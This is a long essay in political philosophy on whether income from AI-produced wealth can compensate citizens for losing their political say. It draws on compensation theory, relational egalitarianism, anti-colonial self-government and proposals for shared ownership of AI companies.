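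A stricter version of the threshold view ranks goods, so that no amount of a lower good makes up for a lack of a higher one. The philosopher John Rawls ranked basic liberties above income, though only once people's basic needs are met. Wolff and de Shalit object that even goods of the same rank can fail to make up for one another. They imagine a government that leaves disabled people facing discrimination and offers them extra police protection and fast-track legal services instead. These are also liberties, or close to it, but they don't make up for the missing ones. Similarly, stronger protection for free speech would not make up for lacking a vote.

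The mildest claim is that the trade may be worth making and still leave a loss. Wolff and de Shalit describe a young man who took six months off work for chemotherapy, then learned that his employer's insurance entitled him to a huge sum. He was delighted, and much better off with the money than without it, but he still had his scars and his anxiety. A defender of the exchange can accept most of this claim. A welfarist also thinks the citizen has lost something, but disagrees with Wolff and de Shalit about whether a person who is as well off overall as she was before is still owed anything.

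### Why cash often misses the loss

Wolff and de Shalit argue that there is more than one kind of disadvantage. If all disadvantages were larger or smaller amounts of the same thing, and money could remedy some of them, then enough money could remedy all of them. But they hold that money is the wrong remedy for some disadvantages, so their argument depends on their examples of these.

In one example, a woman trips on a broken paving stone in a badly lit street. She writes to the local authority from her sickbed, asking it to repair the pavement and put up proper lights because other people might get hurt. The authority sends her money for her pain and five lost days of work. She had asked, as a citizen, for a change that would protect others in the future, but the authority treated her letter as a private claim about her own past injury. Exchanging political agency for AI-produced wealth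 does something similar on a much larger scale. A citizen who wants her country to stay out of a war gets a bigger income, which she never asked for.

In another example, disabled people can't get to work because of how offices and transport are built. The government could adapt the offices and transport or pay disabled people cash compensation. Suppose cash is cheaper and disabled people prefer it. Wolff and de Shalit still have reservations, because work gives people relationships, skills and a sense of contributing to others' lives, which are a source of self-respect they may not notice losing.

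Payment can even make matters worse. In *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (2006), Wolff told Sandrine Berges that he began to doubt cash as a universal remedy while thinking about welfare tests that force claimants to prove they lack talent. Paying people for that humiliation would not remove it and might add to it, so society would have to stop humiliating them instead.

These cases share the idea of discharging a claim, which means leaving the victim nothing more to complain about. If John carelessly costs Rachel money, he discharges her claim by repaying it, perhaps with interest. If Smith spreads lies about Jones's private life, a payment isn't enough, and Smith also owes a public retraction. Wolff and de Shalit think this holds even if Jones would have preferred a larger sum and no apology. By this standard, if someone lost her political say, only restoring it would discharge her claim.

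They accept that cash can fully make up for the loss of a job that someone valued only for the wages. They also concede that a critic may not share their intuitions. Those intuitions are hardest to share when the recipients prefer the money, as the disabled workers do, and this is the case most like that of a citizen who is pleased with the exchange.

The formal argument also has a gap, because it assumes that a larger sum of money can always make up for a larger loss. A welfarist who thinks the benefits of money level off can agree that cash fails in some of these cases and still believe that well-being is one thing. She has more trouble explaining Jones's case, since he got what he preferred and, according to Wolff and de Shalit, still has a complaint.

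They also think cash can't remedy the loss of a place. People evacuated after a chemical spill often report losing their sense of place as well as their property, and they need their old home back, cleaned up and habitable. *Climate Change Refugees, Compensation and Rectification* (de Shalit, 2011) applies the idea to people whom climate change drives out for good. As Madock reports the argument, a sense of place is what Sen calls a functioning, because it supports a person's identity. A new place can't take over that role, money is incommensurable with a sense of place, and permanent loss is worse than temporary exile because nobody can go back.

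Political membership can matter to people in a similar way, particularly where their grandparents fought for independence or the vote. Permanence would matter there too, because people under military occupation can look forward to the next free election, while the exchange offers no such prospect. But the argument applies only to those whose identity depends on belonging to a self-governing people. Madock recommends adding apologies and truth commissions when compensation falls short, but it is hard to see how rulers could sincerely apologise for taking away people's political say while still refusing to restore it.

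### Whether satisfied recipients have been compensated

Capability theorists argue that people adapt their preferences to what they can get, so even if nine in ten citizens said they were satisfied ten years into the exchange, its defenders could not take this as proof that the money worked. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen 1987) gives the example of a disabled man who has resigned himself to his condition and "takes pleasure in small mercies". If we measure his life by happiness or satisfied desires, we miss that he can't move about freely.

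Contentment is even less informative in good times. Sen notes in his essay on democracy that vulnerable people in Indonesia may not have missed democracy while the economy kept growing, but missed it badly during the financial crisis of the late 1990s, when nobody in power had to listen to them. The guaranteed income would protect citizens under the exchange from that kind of crisis, but not from an epidemic or a war.

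People can adapt to losing political agency without resigning themselves to it. A citizen who once spent her evenings at party meetings may take up the cello and come to value it as much. She has found a new end, as Robert Goodin's ends-displacing compensation is supposed to help people do. Another citizen may have stopped wanting a say in politics because wanting it was painful. Both would give the same answer in a survey. One way to tell them apart would be to restore their say for a few years and then ask whether they would sell it back, but the exchange does not allow this. Someone born after the exchange would have even less to compare her life with.

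The preferences of people who treasure their vote are also suspect, since schools and national ceremonies may have taught them to value it. Nussbaum accepts that preferences in general are unreliable, and says that what belongs on her list of capabilities depends on the quality of the arguments, however many people support them. Adaptive preferences therefore make citizens' satisfaction weaker evidence that they were compensated, but showing that they lost something important requires a separate argument for the value of having a political say.

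### The citizen who never votes

Jason Brennan's dog groomer, Amy, has no interest in politics. If she would never vote or protest, then exchanging her political agency for a share of AI-produced wealth removes an option she would not have used, which is no loss under standard economics. Sen describes a parallel case in consumer theory, where a shopper counts as exactly as well off as before if every bundle of goods she could afford disappears except the one she was going to buy anyway.

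Sen thinks the theory conflates how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom contributes to her well-being. Amy plainly has less freedom after the exchange, because before it she abstained, like the person who fasts, and afterwards she has nothing to abstain from. Nussbaum adds that options are valuable in themselves, though she concedes that capabilities would be pointless if nobody ever used any of them.

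But even if unused options matter, it still isn't clear why the option to take part in politics should matter more to Amy than a trivial one. Freedom of worship is perhaps the best comparison. A law that barred an atheist from every church would not change how she spends her week, but she would still have good reason to object to it. She might convert one day, just as Amy might become interested in politics if the government planned an airport behind her shop. Even if neither ever changes, the government has made a decision for each of them that was hers to make. This explains how Amy can have a complaint, but it doesn't show that her life goes noticeably worse, and on $150,000 it may go much better.

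### Paternalism

Telling Amy that she lacks something essential can sound condescending. Nussbaum usually answers that governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. She would not force anyone to vote or to live healthily. She disagrees with Richard Arneson, who has defended policies that push people into healthy lifestyles.

The answer works less well when Amy wants to sell the capability itself. If choice matters, she might say, she should be free to choose the money. Nussbaum makes an exception for respect. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can hand back in return for respectful treatment. Anyone who keeps the penny is humiliated by the government. Nussbaum thinks no government may offer such a choice, and she would ban slavery even where a person agreed to it by contract. Amy's exchange resembles the penny scheme,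 with $100,000 a year in place of the penny.

The resemblance is close enough only if losing a say is a humiliation even when everyone outside the ruling group loses it together. If it is, Nussbaum's rule restrains the government and not Amy, who can still ignore politics for the rest of her life. If it isn't, the rule overrides Amy's judgment about her own good, and the charge of paternalism has some force. Amy's sale would also help strip her neighbours of a power they could only use jointly, so they have a reason to object that has nothing to do with protecting her from herself.

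### Trade-offs in every budget

Governments routinely trade capabilities against one another. A finance minister who moves money from hospitals to schools in effect decides how much health a given amount of education is worth. A critic may argue that if she can do that, there must also be a rate at which income makes up for lost political agency.

Wolff concedes much of this. He told Berges that he sympathizes with treating each kind of disadvantage separately, giving medicine to the sick and housing to the badly housed, but that this approach fails when there isn't enough money for everyone. Somebody then has to judge whose need is most urgent overall. Sen likewise says that we cannot avoid weighting different capabilities.

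However, putting one need first does not compensate for the one that has to wait. A patient whose hospital closes to pay for a school receives nothing in place of treatment. Budgets also usually change capabilities only slightly, and small trade-offs are a poor guide to what would compensate for losing political agency entirely.

A harder objection is that Wolff and de Shalit's reasoning could make almost any good irreplaceable. They admit that for a connoisseur no amount of Roquefort makes up for a shortage of Brie. They respond by grouping goods by how well they substitute for one another. Another cheese replaces Gorgonzola better than a pair of gloves does, and gloves replace a lost hat better than they replace a lost book. By that standard, a vote in a city council would be a closer substitute for a lost national vote than any income, but the exchange excludes local power too.

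They also propose a way to judge overall advantage without agreeing on one set of weights. Researchers would ask citizens, experts and officials how heavily they weigh different disadvantages, then check whether the ranking of people stays roughly the same whichever weights they use. The farmer would probably be better off overall under most weightings, since extreme poverty damages health, schooling and security. The office worker was already comfortable on $50,000, so whether she was better off would depend heavily on how much weight each person gave to having a say.

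## The self-government view that no benefit replaces an equal say

Defenders of the self-government view object to the exchange because it makes some people the superiors of others, and they think no income changes that. A hermit alone on an island has no say in any collective decision, so she lacks the political capability on Martha Nussbaum's list as completely as a citizen under the exchange does. But the objection does not apply to her, because nobody is her superior.

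The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division among egalitarians. Distributive egalitarians want everyone to have an equal share of some good, such as money, welfare or capabilities. Relational egalitarians want people to live together as equals, without social hierarchies. Wilson's (2024) review of *The Pecking Order*, a book by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, traces the current debate about such relations to Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?*

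Anderson was attacking theories that treat justice as compensating people for bad luck. She imagined the government posting its compensation cheques with a letter explaining what each one was for. People without marketable talents would read that nobody values what little they can produce, so the productive will share some of what they have made. A recipient may need the money, but the reason given for it insults her. A dividend for people whom machines have replaced could come with much the same letter. Anderson would instead guarantee everyone the capabilities needed to function as an equal citizen. This borrows from the capability approach, but she chooses those capabilities because they let people face one another as equals.

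Relational egalitarians can more easily account for the citizen born after the exchange, who has no earlier position to restore. Her complaint about standing does not depend on the past, because a few people have power over her now and she has none over them. It does not depend on what she wants either, so Amy the dog groomer has the same complaint even if she never thinks of making it.

### Kolodny's argument

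*Rule Over None II* (Kolodny, 2014) argues that democracy matters because it is part of a society in which nobody is above anybody else. It rejects the views that democracy is justified by giving people what they want, making them autonomous or offering them worthwhile civic activities. *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny, 2023) builds this into a general theory of social hierarchy. Applied to the exchange of political agency for AI-produced wealth, the theory yields an argument with three premises.

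1. A person has a complaint if another individual has lasting power or authority over her that she does not have over him, unless something tempers the difference.
2. Whoever controls the state has such power over everyone else, and only an equal opportunity to influence how they use it would temper it enough.
3. A payment from the people in control makes her richer but leaves their power over her as it was.

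If all three are true, the citizen on $150,000 still has her complaint, and she would still have it on $1 million.

Kolodny supports the claim that inferiority is objectionable in itself with judgments that most people already make. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, a boss can offer overtime to two equally deserving workers who both want it. Compared with offering none, giving two hours to one worker and nothing to the other, for no reason, benefits one and leaves the other no worse off, yet it seems the worse thing to do. Unequal treatment alone can't explain why, because a driver who picks up one hitchhiker has no duty to pick up the next. Kolodny's explanation is that the boss has authority over the workers, while the driver has none over the hitchhikers. *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny, 2024), a short account of the book, concludes that fair shares and natural rights can't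 make sense of many familiar political ideas, and that people also object to standing beneath someone.

Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, finds this powerful but incomplete. Kolodny can base people's claims to a better life on their interest in flourishing, but he names no comparable interest behind their claim against inferiority. Sharp wonders whether the objection to hierarchy rests on its effects on people's agency and well-being or on the respect we owe them. If hierarchy is bad only for its effects on well-being, a welfarist can count those effects as part of the value of having a say, and a large enough income might outweigh them. Kolodny needs hierarchy to be bad in itself, but he supports that claim only with intuitions about cases. Relying on intuitions in this way is common in moral philosophy, but it will not persuade a determined welfarist.

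### What a payment leaves as it was

Kolodny accepts that wages can sometimes compensate a worker for long hours or for dull and dangerous work. These are complaints about how well her life goes, and she could have the same ones if she worked for herself. Being under a boss's orders is a separate complaint, which arises because the wage buys her continuing obedience. Someone who sells a sack of rice, by contrast, can take the money and never see the buyer again. Giving up political agency in return for AI-produced wealth is more like working for a wage than selling rice. A worker can usually resign, but a citizen who wanted to leave this arrangement would have to emigrate and might find every other country run in the same way.

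An offer can even improve a person's options and still be an abuse of power. In another of Kolodny's cases, a boss has sufficient reason either to fire an employee or to keep him. The boss tells the employee he can stay if he washes the boss's car. The employee now has an option that nobody owed him, but the boss has wronged him by using his position for personal ends.

It is also unclear what the $150,000 would pay for. On Kolodny's view, people have a claim to help from anyone who can improve their lives without greatly burdening others or treating them unfairly. The owners of machines that produce nearly everything could afford to help a great deal. If they already owe much of the $150,000 for that reason, that part would settle an existing debt and couldn't also count as payment for everyone's say. This doesn't prove that no payment could be enough.

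*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) compares Kolodny's complaint with the republican complaint about domination. Even the slave of a kindly master has the republican complaint, because the master could always turn cruel. Kolodny gives less weight to what rulers could do. He thinks the way they actually use their power can keep it from making anyone their inferior, which leaves a gap in his argument against the exchange.

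### Whether impartial rulers would be enough

Differences in power bother people less when they are brief, narrow or easy to escape. The state is hard to escape, so Kolodny looks for other conditions that would temper its power. One is that an office should exist for impersonal reasons, not to provide the official with an income or advance his relatives' careers. Another is that the official should have no more discretion than those reasons require. Together, these conditions separate the office from the person in it, so that a taxpayer obeys the tax office rather than the individual official.

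If the rulers under the exchange take no bribes, follow published rules and use their power only for the public good, they might satisfy both conditions without holding an election. Kolodny also lists equal influence among the tempering factors, but according to Wilson he admits that his case for democracy is vulnerable on this point, because equal consideration or treatment might be enough without equal influence. Sharp calls this a striking departure from Kolodny's earlier work. The claim that only an equal say will do is therefore the weakest step in the argument, and Kolodny, who has developed the view furthest, no longer insists on it.

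Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and everyone tends to interpret other people's interests in terms of their own. Even a ruler who sincerely tries to be fair will therefore act on a conception of fairness that suits people like him, and those who see things differently will have to live in a society shaped by his judgment. Christiano concludes that only an equal say in settling these disagreements treats everyone's judgment and interests as equal in a way everyone can see.

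An identical cheque for every citizen is also a very public form of equality, and easier to verify than the fairness of an electoral system. But it settles only how much money each citizen gets. The ruler would still decide what equal treatment means for everything else, such as which languages schools use. Christiano's argument is stronger the more deeply citizens disagree about such matters, and few societies agree on nearly everything.

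### Losing votes in a country of millions

People with an equal say often don't get their way. If 30% of voters oppose a war and the country goes to war, they have to live with a decision others made, as citizens under the exchange do. It is hard to maintain that the outvoted 30% are ruling themselves.

Kolodny argues that democracy can't free anyone from the will of the majority as a whole, but offers the more modest assurance that no individual has more influence over that will than any other. A citizen who opposed a war had one vote, and so did the neighbour who supported it. This is a good answer for people who win some votes and lose others, but it is much less comforting to a linguistic minority of 10% that loses every vote on its schools for fifty years. Christiano treats such persistent minorities as a failure of public equality and a limit on democracy's authority. Members of such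 a minority would give up little real influence if they exchanged their say for transfers of wealth, and some might reasonably prefer an impartial ruler who provided those transfers.

The self-government complaint is about how one person's power compares with another's, so the tiny odds of casting a deciding vote matter less than they did in the welfarist's calculation. Among 100 million voters, each has a hundred-millionth of the power, and nobody has more. If twelve people then take all of it, each voter loses a share that was of little use to her alone, but she also becomes subordinate to those twelve people.

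But officials make most decisions, and they have far more power than voters. Kolodny's solution is that no citizen is beneath the officials if citizens have equal influence over a body, the People, and the People control the officials. Wilson explains that for this, the People must be able to choose who holds office, constrain or overrule officials' decisions, and give officials instructions that they follow.

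Elections alone may achieve little of this. Sharp points out that a bondsman who joins a million others in choosing their next master is still in bondage. Kolodny can answer that elections must be regular and that officials must see themselves as carrying out the popular will. Sharp doubts that voters are clearly at the top of the hierarchy in any realistic democracy, because candidates shape voters' views as well as respond to them, and many voters have no settled opinions on policy. Kolodny also thinks that equal influence requires limits on wealth inequality, because money buys influence.

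By that standard, the citizen with $50,000 and a vote was never fully the equal of a large donor or a minister, so the exchange takes only a partial equality from her. Her loss is smaller than the theory's language of superiors and inferiors suggests, but going from a flawed say to none is still a large change in her standing relative to the people in charge.

### Equality without a say

David Estlund observes that philosophers who defend democracy for reasons other than its results commonly appeal to a right to equal power over political outcomes, or to non-hierarchical arrangements. But if each person's share of power is too small to use, and what matters is that nobody has more, people might be just as equal with no power at all. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that fairness can't be the whole case for voting, because flipping a coin between two policies, which gives nobody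 any influence, would be fair as well.

A society ruled by an AI system that no human controls would be equal in this way. Kolodny's theory seems to give citizens no grounds to object to such a ruler's rank, since he holds that only a natural person can be someone's superior. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether you are the equal of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter & Gamble, and the same would presumably be true of an AI system. Citizens could still complain if it harmed them or neglected their interests, but not about being beneath it. If a company's directors control the system, citizens can again complain of being beneath someone, because the directors are people and each of them has power over everyone else.

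On this theory, it matters greatly whether power passes to the owners of AI or to AI itself. Many people would find the second outcome at least as troubling. They may be confused, or they may care about taking part in deciding how their society lives, as well as about having no superiors. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) doubts whether belonging to a self-governing polity is valuable. Those who disagree need to explain why it is, and the fullest explanations come from debates about colonial rule.

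### Well-run alien rule

The political theorist Anna Stilz thinks colonised peoples would have had a claim to independence even if they had been governed well and given seats in the imperial parliament. Her *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) compares three explanations of why colonial powers had to leave: they ruled unjustly, their subjects had no democratic representation, and their subjects could not affirm the institutions over them as their own. Stilz prefers the third because better government would have answered the first complaint and seats in parliament the second, but the claim to independence would have remained.

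Stilz uses postwar Germany as a test in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019). Suppose the Allies had governed their zones justly after 1945 and then annexed them instead of handing power back. Most readers will think this would have wronged the Germans, even if the courts, schools and wages were as good as under a German government. Stilz explains the wrong by arguing that people have an interest in what institutions do for them and another in being able to see those institutions as something they make together. On this view, $150,000 a year under the exchange serves only the first interest.

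Stilz's explanation also applies to a ruling AI system, since citizens could find its institutions as alien as a foreign governor's. But it gives a weaker objection if citizens sincerely affirm the arrangement. If nine in ten endorsed the exchange after open debate, partly because of the payments, they might regard the result as their own. Kolodny's complaint against human superiors wouldn't depend on citizens' attitudes in this way.

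Anti-colonial politicians put the point more strongly, ranking self-government above good government. The *Accra Evening News*, which Kwame Nkrumah founded in the Gold Coast in 1948 and which spoke for his Convention People's Party, carried the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." The motto closely follows a Latin saying that Rousseau quoted in *The Social Contract*. The British Liberal leader Henry Campbell-Bannerman had already said at Stirling on 23 November 1905, when Irish Home Rule was at issue, that "good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves," according to the next day's *Daily News*.

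Both men's careers show that a people's independence is different from an equal say for each of its members. As prime minister, Campbell-Bannerman restored self-government to the Transvaal, but only white men could vote, so "the people themselves" excluded most of the population. Nkrumah told the Gold Coast assembly in 1953 that self-government was a means to a good life for all and not an end in itself. After independence, his government introduced detention without trial in 1958 and made Ghana a one-party state in 1964. Ghanaians were free of foreign rule, but most had little say over their own rulers. The exchange could likewise take away people's equal say while leaving their country fully independent.

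The political theorist Charles Beitz denies that self-government has this special rank. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), he argues that colonial peoples had a right to independence because it was a way to escape injustice, and that the case for independence weakens where it would make a society less just. His view can explain why most actual colonial rule was wrong without appealing to a separate value of self-government, since colonial governments took land, imposed forced labour and treated their subjects as racial inferiors.

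The history is also a poor test, because alien rule and bad rule nearly always came together and it is hard to tell which one people hated. Late colonial Hong Kong comes closer to separating them. London appointed its governor, and residents directly elected no members of its legislature until 1991, but they had extensive private freedoms, and by the mid-1990s their average income was higher than Britain's. Beitz could say that such a government did its subjects little wrong, so long as nothing better was available. Stilz could say that it owed them a chance to choose their own institutions, including the option of keeping the ones they had. People do have the intuition that they should have their own government, but in the invented German case it may carry over from crueller regimes, so the dispute between Stilz and Beitz remains open.

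### Keeping wealth and power apart

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer objects both to letting the wealthy turn their wealth into power and to giving everyone else money in place of power. He argues that different goods have different meanings in a society, and that each should go to people for reasons that fit its meaning, so medical care should go to the sick and public office to those their fellow citizens choose. He considers inequality in one good tolerable as long as having more of it doesn't also give people more of the others. Money is especially likely to do this, so Walzer lists things it shouldn't be able to buy. Political power is on the list, as are votes, which citizens may not sell.

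Walzer's most useful example is Pullman, Illinois. In the 1880s George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town near Chicago for his workers, with brick houses, parks and a library. His company owned the whole town and ran it the way it ran the factory. The economist Richard Ely visited and called it "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". Walzer argues that owning a town gives nobody a right to govern the people who live there, however good their houses are. The Illinois Supreme Court eventually ordered the company to sell the parts of the town it didn't need for manufacturing.

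Pullman's tenants could at least leave, and by 1894 they had a grievance besides the lack of a vote, because the company had cut their wages but not their rents. Walzer's argument would apply even if the company had never done this, but it has a different weakness because it depends on what a society takes its goods to mean. Most citizens of democracies today think nobody should sell a vote. People who grow up under the exchange might come to see political power as the business of whoever runs the machines, which would weaken Walzer's argument. Kolodny and Christiano avoid this problem because they rely on claims that people have regardless of what their society believes.

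Recent critics of basic income bring similar arguments to AI. Companies choose what to automate, but Liu argues in *Beyond Redistribution* that technology executives who promote a basic income present automation as inevitable, which leaves only compensation for the losers to discuss. Shops, for example, brought in self-checkout to cut labour costs by shifting work to customers, and Liu thinks employees should have had a voice in such decisions. She wants stronger unions, employee ownership and new rules on data and corporate governance, so that workers share power over technology as well as the income from it.

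In *AI, universal basic income, and power*, Bélisle-Pipon (2025) argues that a basic income from AI's owners casts them as benefactors and everyone else as passive recipients, which makes the owners' power look legitimate. He draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic violence, a form of domination that works because those beneath it accept it as natural. His argument resembles Anderson's complaint about the letter that comes with the cheque. It also gives a reason to think that payments could worsen the relation between owners and recipients, since people may be slower to challenge a superior who seems generous.

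Both critics are partly objecting to small payments. Liu notes that a fund proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would pay only about $13,500 a year after ten years, and Bélisle-Pipon describes a minimal safety net. A secure $150,000 would answer that part of their criticism, but not Liu's point about who decides what the machines do. Symbolic violence is harder to assess because, on Bourdieu's account, the recipients' approval can itself be a sign that it is working. Adaptive preferences raise the same difficulty.

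### A poorer world of equals

Taken by itself, the claim against inferiority favours a society in which everyone has $30,000 and an equal say over one in which everyone has $150,000 and a few people rule. It also favours leaving the farmer on $2,000 a year with her vote over giving her $50,000 without it. Philosophers call this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. It is most serious in the farmer's case, because her children may die of something that $50,000 would easily pay to cure. Kolodny's overtime case suggests that people do sometimes mind an inequality that makes nobody poorer, but two hours of overtime is a small sacrifice for equality.

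Kolodny avoids the harshest conclusion because he recognises claims to a better life alongside claims against inferiority. He describes the objection to being under another person's authority as pro tanto, meaning that it counts against an arrangement but other considerations can outweigh it. In his 2025 replies he allows that a policy in defiance of the people's will might be the right one on balance, though it still wouldn't be democratic. So his view doesn't forbid the exchange. For the farmer, food and medicine could well outweigh an equal say. The office worker's case is different because an extra $100,000 a year on top of a comfortable income meets no urgent need.

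Even when the money outweighs the claim to an equal say, the complaint remains. Wilson explains that a claim, in Kolodny's sense, gives others an especially stringent reason to act, and that failing to meet it usually leaves the claimholder with a complaint. The farmer's rulers would therefore still owe her an equal say. They would have to restore it once they could do so without returning her to poverty, but a permanent exchange never restores it.

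Walzer's argument and Nkrumah's motto support a stricter verdict. Walzer would block the sale of political power at any price, and in Nkrumah's motto, self-government is worth the danger. Walzer can soften this for the farmer because he also thinks a political community must provide for its members' needs, so her country should feed her without taking her vote in return. But if sharing power really would destroy the wealth, anyone who holds the strict view must accept that the farmer's vote matters more than her children's medicine.

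## The case for shared ownership with votes instead of shared income

Two citizens each receive $150,000 a year from the profits of the same AI companies. One gets it as a government cheque, and the other as dividends on shares that come with a vote on who sits on the companies' boards. They can buy the same things, but only the shareholder has a say in what the companies do. Some people therefore argue for sharing out ownership of AI companies, including votes, and not just the income. They think people keep some agency if they own the machines and vote on how to use them, but none if they only receive the proceeds.

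Shared ownership with votes avoids part of the loss of political agency instead of compensating for it. A vote on what AI companies do comes closer than cash to Robert Goodin's means-replacing compensation, because it gives a citizen another way to pursue the same end, influence over how her society lives. If enough of these votes were effective, she would no longer be exchanging political agency for wealth.

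Shareholder votes could cover some important decisions. If a few firms' machines did most of a country's work, their boards would decide what to build, how fast to automate and who could use the most capable systems. But shareholders don't vote on whether to go to war, how to sentence burglars or which languages schools teach in. Even perfect shareholder control would therefore restore only part of the political agency that citizens had lost.

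### What citizens can decide under each scheme

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the assets that produce the income. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work.

Philanthropy is at the bottom. The owners of the robots value one another's cooperation, and each gives money to the rest of the population because the other owners expect it. Recipients decide only how to spend the money. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

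Under a basic income, the government pays everyone cash. Citizens decide how to spend it, and they can still vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the companies.

With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays out the returns. It can influence companies as a shareholder as well as through legislation, and it keeps its votes and dividends even if a company moves abroad. Citizens share this control only through their government.

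Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens themselves. They vote as shareholders and receive the dividends directly, not through the state. How much they can decide depends on the kind of share. A citizen with non-voting shares can at most choose whether to keep or sell them, and some schemes would restrict selling. Other designs could let small shareholders veto certain changes in company policy.

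Trammell and Ho add an extreme version in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment, fitted with a device that lets her direct it, shut it down or destroy it. They admit that these "kill switches" might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly. But while a strike in the exchange achieves nothing because nobody needs the strikers' labour, citizens who could switch off the machines would again have something to withhold.

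The order is not strict. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of separate small shareholdings would. They also claim that any sovereign fund gives more control than a basic income, but this is true for citizens only if they control the state. Under the exchange they do not, so with either a basic income or a sovereign fund, as with philanthropy, they decide how to spend the money and the people in charge decide everything else. The fund would even give those people more power, because they could then run the companies as owners too.

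Universal basic capital is a stronger proposal than shared income because the shareholder's vote does not pass through the government. But that vote still depends on company law, over which shareholders have no say under the exchange, so rulers could let boards ignore them. The exchange could guarantee shareholders' rights along with private liberties, but rulers would then be promising to share some of their power, which is a bigger concession than promising to keep paying.

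### Why not let people buy their own votes?

Anyone with a generous income could buy shares. Trammell and Ho note that people could spend a basic income on bonds, non-voting shares, slightly more expensive voting shares or a family farm. They could also buy no assets and trust that the next payment will come. If a citizen on $150,000 a year can buy voting shares but spends the money on a kitchen instead, it isn't obvious why the state should overrule her.

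Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for handing out control directly: people may make poor choices about saving, concentrated ownership may harm everyone else, and the state may be able to manage assets more cheaply.

People who grew up living on wages and trusting the state to look after them may save too little or invest badly. This matters less if the payments are secure for life, since a citizen who saves nothing will still be comfortable. Citizens might also undervalue a vote until a company's decision affects them, but that is a weak reason to override the choices of everyone who is thinking clearly.

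A better reason to share ownership is the harm that concentrated ownership could cause. Trammell and Ho worry that in a world of self-replicating drones, the wealthiest people could use their machines to gain undue political or economic influence. Spreading ownership would protect people who own nothing as well as the new owners. They compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects gun owners' neighbours from oppression too.

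Ordinary buyers have little reason to take this into account. Suppose a citizen can buy a set of shares for $20,000 with votes or $19,600 without. Her votes would almost never change a result, so she sensibly saves the $400. If all 340 million Americans do the same, they save $136 billion and leave the founders with every vote. The price of each vote is low because a single vote rarely matters, not because shared control is worth little. A government could prevent this by giving out voting shares and banning their sale, but then people could not sell shares they might not want.

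The argument from cost supports collective ownership but weighs against giving each citizen her own vote. Some private companies accept only large investors, and managing millions of small portfolios is expensive. Millions of small shareholders would also find it hard to agree on how to vote. A single fund could solve these problems, but it would vote on everyone's behalf.

Many supporters of shared ownership care mainly about whether the payments will last. Trammell and Ho discuss the fear that a state will stop supporting people whose work it no longer needs, and reply that rich countries already make large transfers to elderly and disabled people. If the payments are certain to continue, worry about losing them is no longer a reason for shared ownership, and the case for it must rest on the control it gives people.

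### Rawls and Dahl on ownership

John Rawls contrasted welfare-state capitalism with property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade. Welfare-state capitalism guarantees everyone a decent minimum income but lets a small class own most of the productive property. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and education widely from the start. Rawls thought this would put all citizens "in a position to manage their own affairs" and stop a few owners from controlling the economy and, through it, politics.

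In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Manning, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, contrast two futures with AI. In one, most people live on a basic income and hope that nobody cuts it. In the other, people own AI tools and assets early enough to start businesses and pursue their own projects. Huang and Manning think people would be participants in the second future rather than dependents, as they would be in the first.

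Huang and Manning also report that Rawls ranked property-owning democracy above every other system he considered. But in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls accepted that a liberal form of socialism could also be just, and thought the choice between the two depended on a country's history. His main objection was to concentrated control of capital, and dividing shares among individuals is only one way to prevent it.

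Rawls assumed that citizens would have equal political rights, and he wanted capital to be widely owned partly to keep the rich from dominating elections. His argument therefore supports owning capital as well as having a vote, but it gives no reason to think that shares could replace a political say that people have lost.

The political scientist Robert Dahl came closer to treating company votes as political rights. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), he argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it is also justified in governing firms, because both make binding decisions for the people under them. He favoured firms that employees own together and govern with one vote each. Spain's Mondragon cooperatives, which Huang and Manning cite as a model for spreading the gains from AI, work roughly this way.

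Dahl argues that a person should have a vote in a firm because it governs her, whether or not she has bought any of it. Ordinary shares instead allot votes by the number of shares owned, so someone with 10,000 shares has 10,000 votes. A scheme that gave every citizen the same number of voting shares would satisfy both principles at first, but votes would become unequal once some people sold their shares to others.

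AI also makes it harder to say who should vote. Dahl was thinking of employees, and a company whose machines do nearly everything might have only a few dozen. Someone could extend his argument to everyone whose life depends on the company's decisions. That seems reasonable for a firm that runs a country's hospitals or power grid, but it needs more support than Dahl's original case, because a patient does not take orders from the hospital's owner as a nurse does.

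### Who gets the money and who gets the vote

Several American proposals from 2026 would give the public a stake in AI companies. They differ widely in how much money they offer, but none clearly gives ordinary citizens votes of their own.

The most ambitious proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax of half the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. According to the bill's official summary, the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year for direct payments to the public and other measures such as health care, education and housing.

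A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the votes. Congress would draw up a list of candidates, the president would nominate commissioners from it, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Besides a chair and vice chair, the commission would have one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The commission's mandate would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

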